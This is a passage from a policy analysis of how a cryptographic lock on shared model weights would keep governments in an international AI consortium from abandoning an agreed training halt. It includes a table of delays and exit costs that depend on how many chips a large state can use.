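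A government that has the weights finishes on day 120, four months before the rival. Without them, it has to start again and finishes on day 240, level with the rival. The lock therefore delays it by 120 days. At the earlier rate of 1 for every nine days, this delay raises the exit cost from 14 to 27.3. Resuming is worth only 16, so the halt now holds.

The more chips the large state can find, the less losing the weights delays it. If the run had lasted *t* days before the halt, and the state has *m* times as many chips as the whole consortium, the delay is *t*/*m* days.

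| Chips the large state can use | Delay from losing the weights | Exit cost with the lock | Does the halt hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many as the consortium | 120 days | 27.3 | Yes |
| As many | 60 days | 20.7 | Yes |
| Twice as many | 30 days | 17.3 | Yes |
| Four times as many | 15 days | 15.7 | No |

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so it might well reach the bottom row if it were willing to commandeer chips from its own companies. The lock also adds less cost if the government thinks it can copy the weights before the chips shut down. A 50% chance of success would halve the added cost.

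The lock gets stronger as a training run goes on, because a state that leaves without the weights loses more finished work. This partly offsets the problem noted earlier, that leaving becomes easier for the United States as the model nears completion.

The lock hardly changes how much a small state would lose by leaving, since the state couldn't finish the run alone even with the weights. But the lock does give it bargaining power, because it holds one of the pieces that the large state needs.

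The locks do much less against governments that agree with one another. Any six founders can open Forethought's lock, whatever the experts think. Even if the safety body held its own key, all nine governments together could abandon the locked model and train a new one on the consortium's chips, which would delay them by 60 days in this example.
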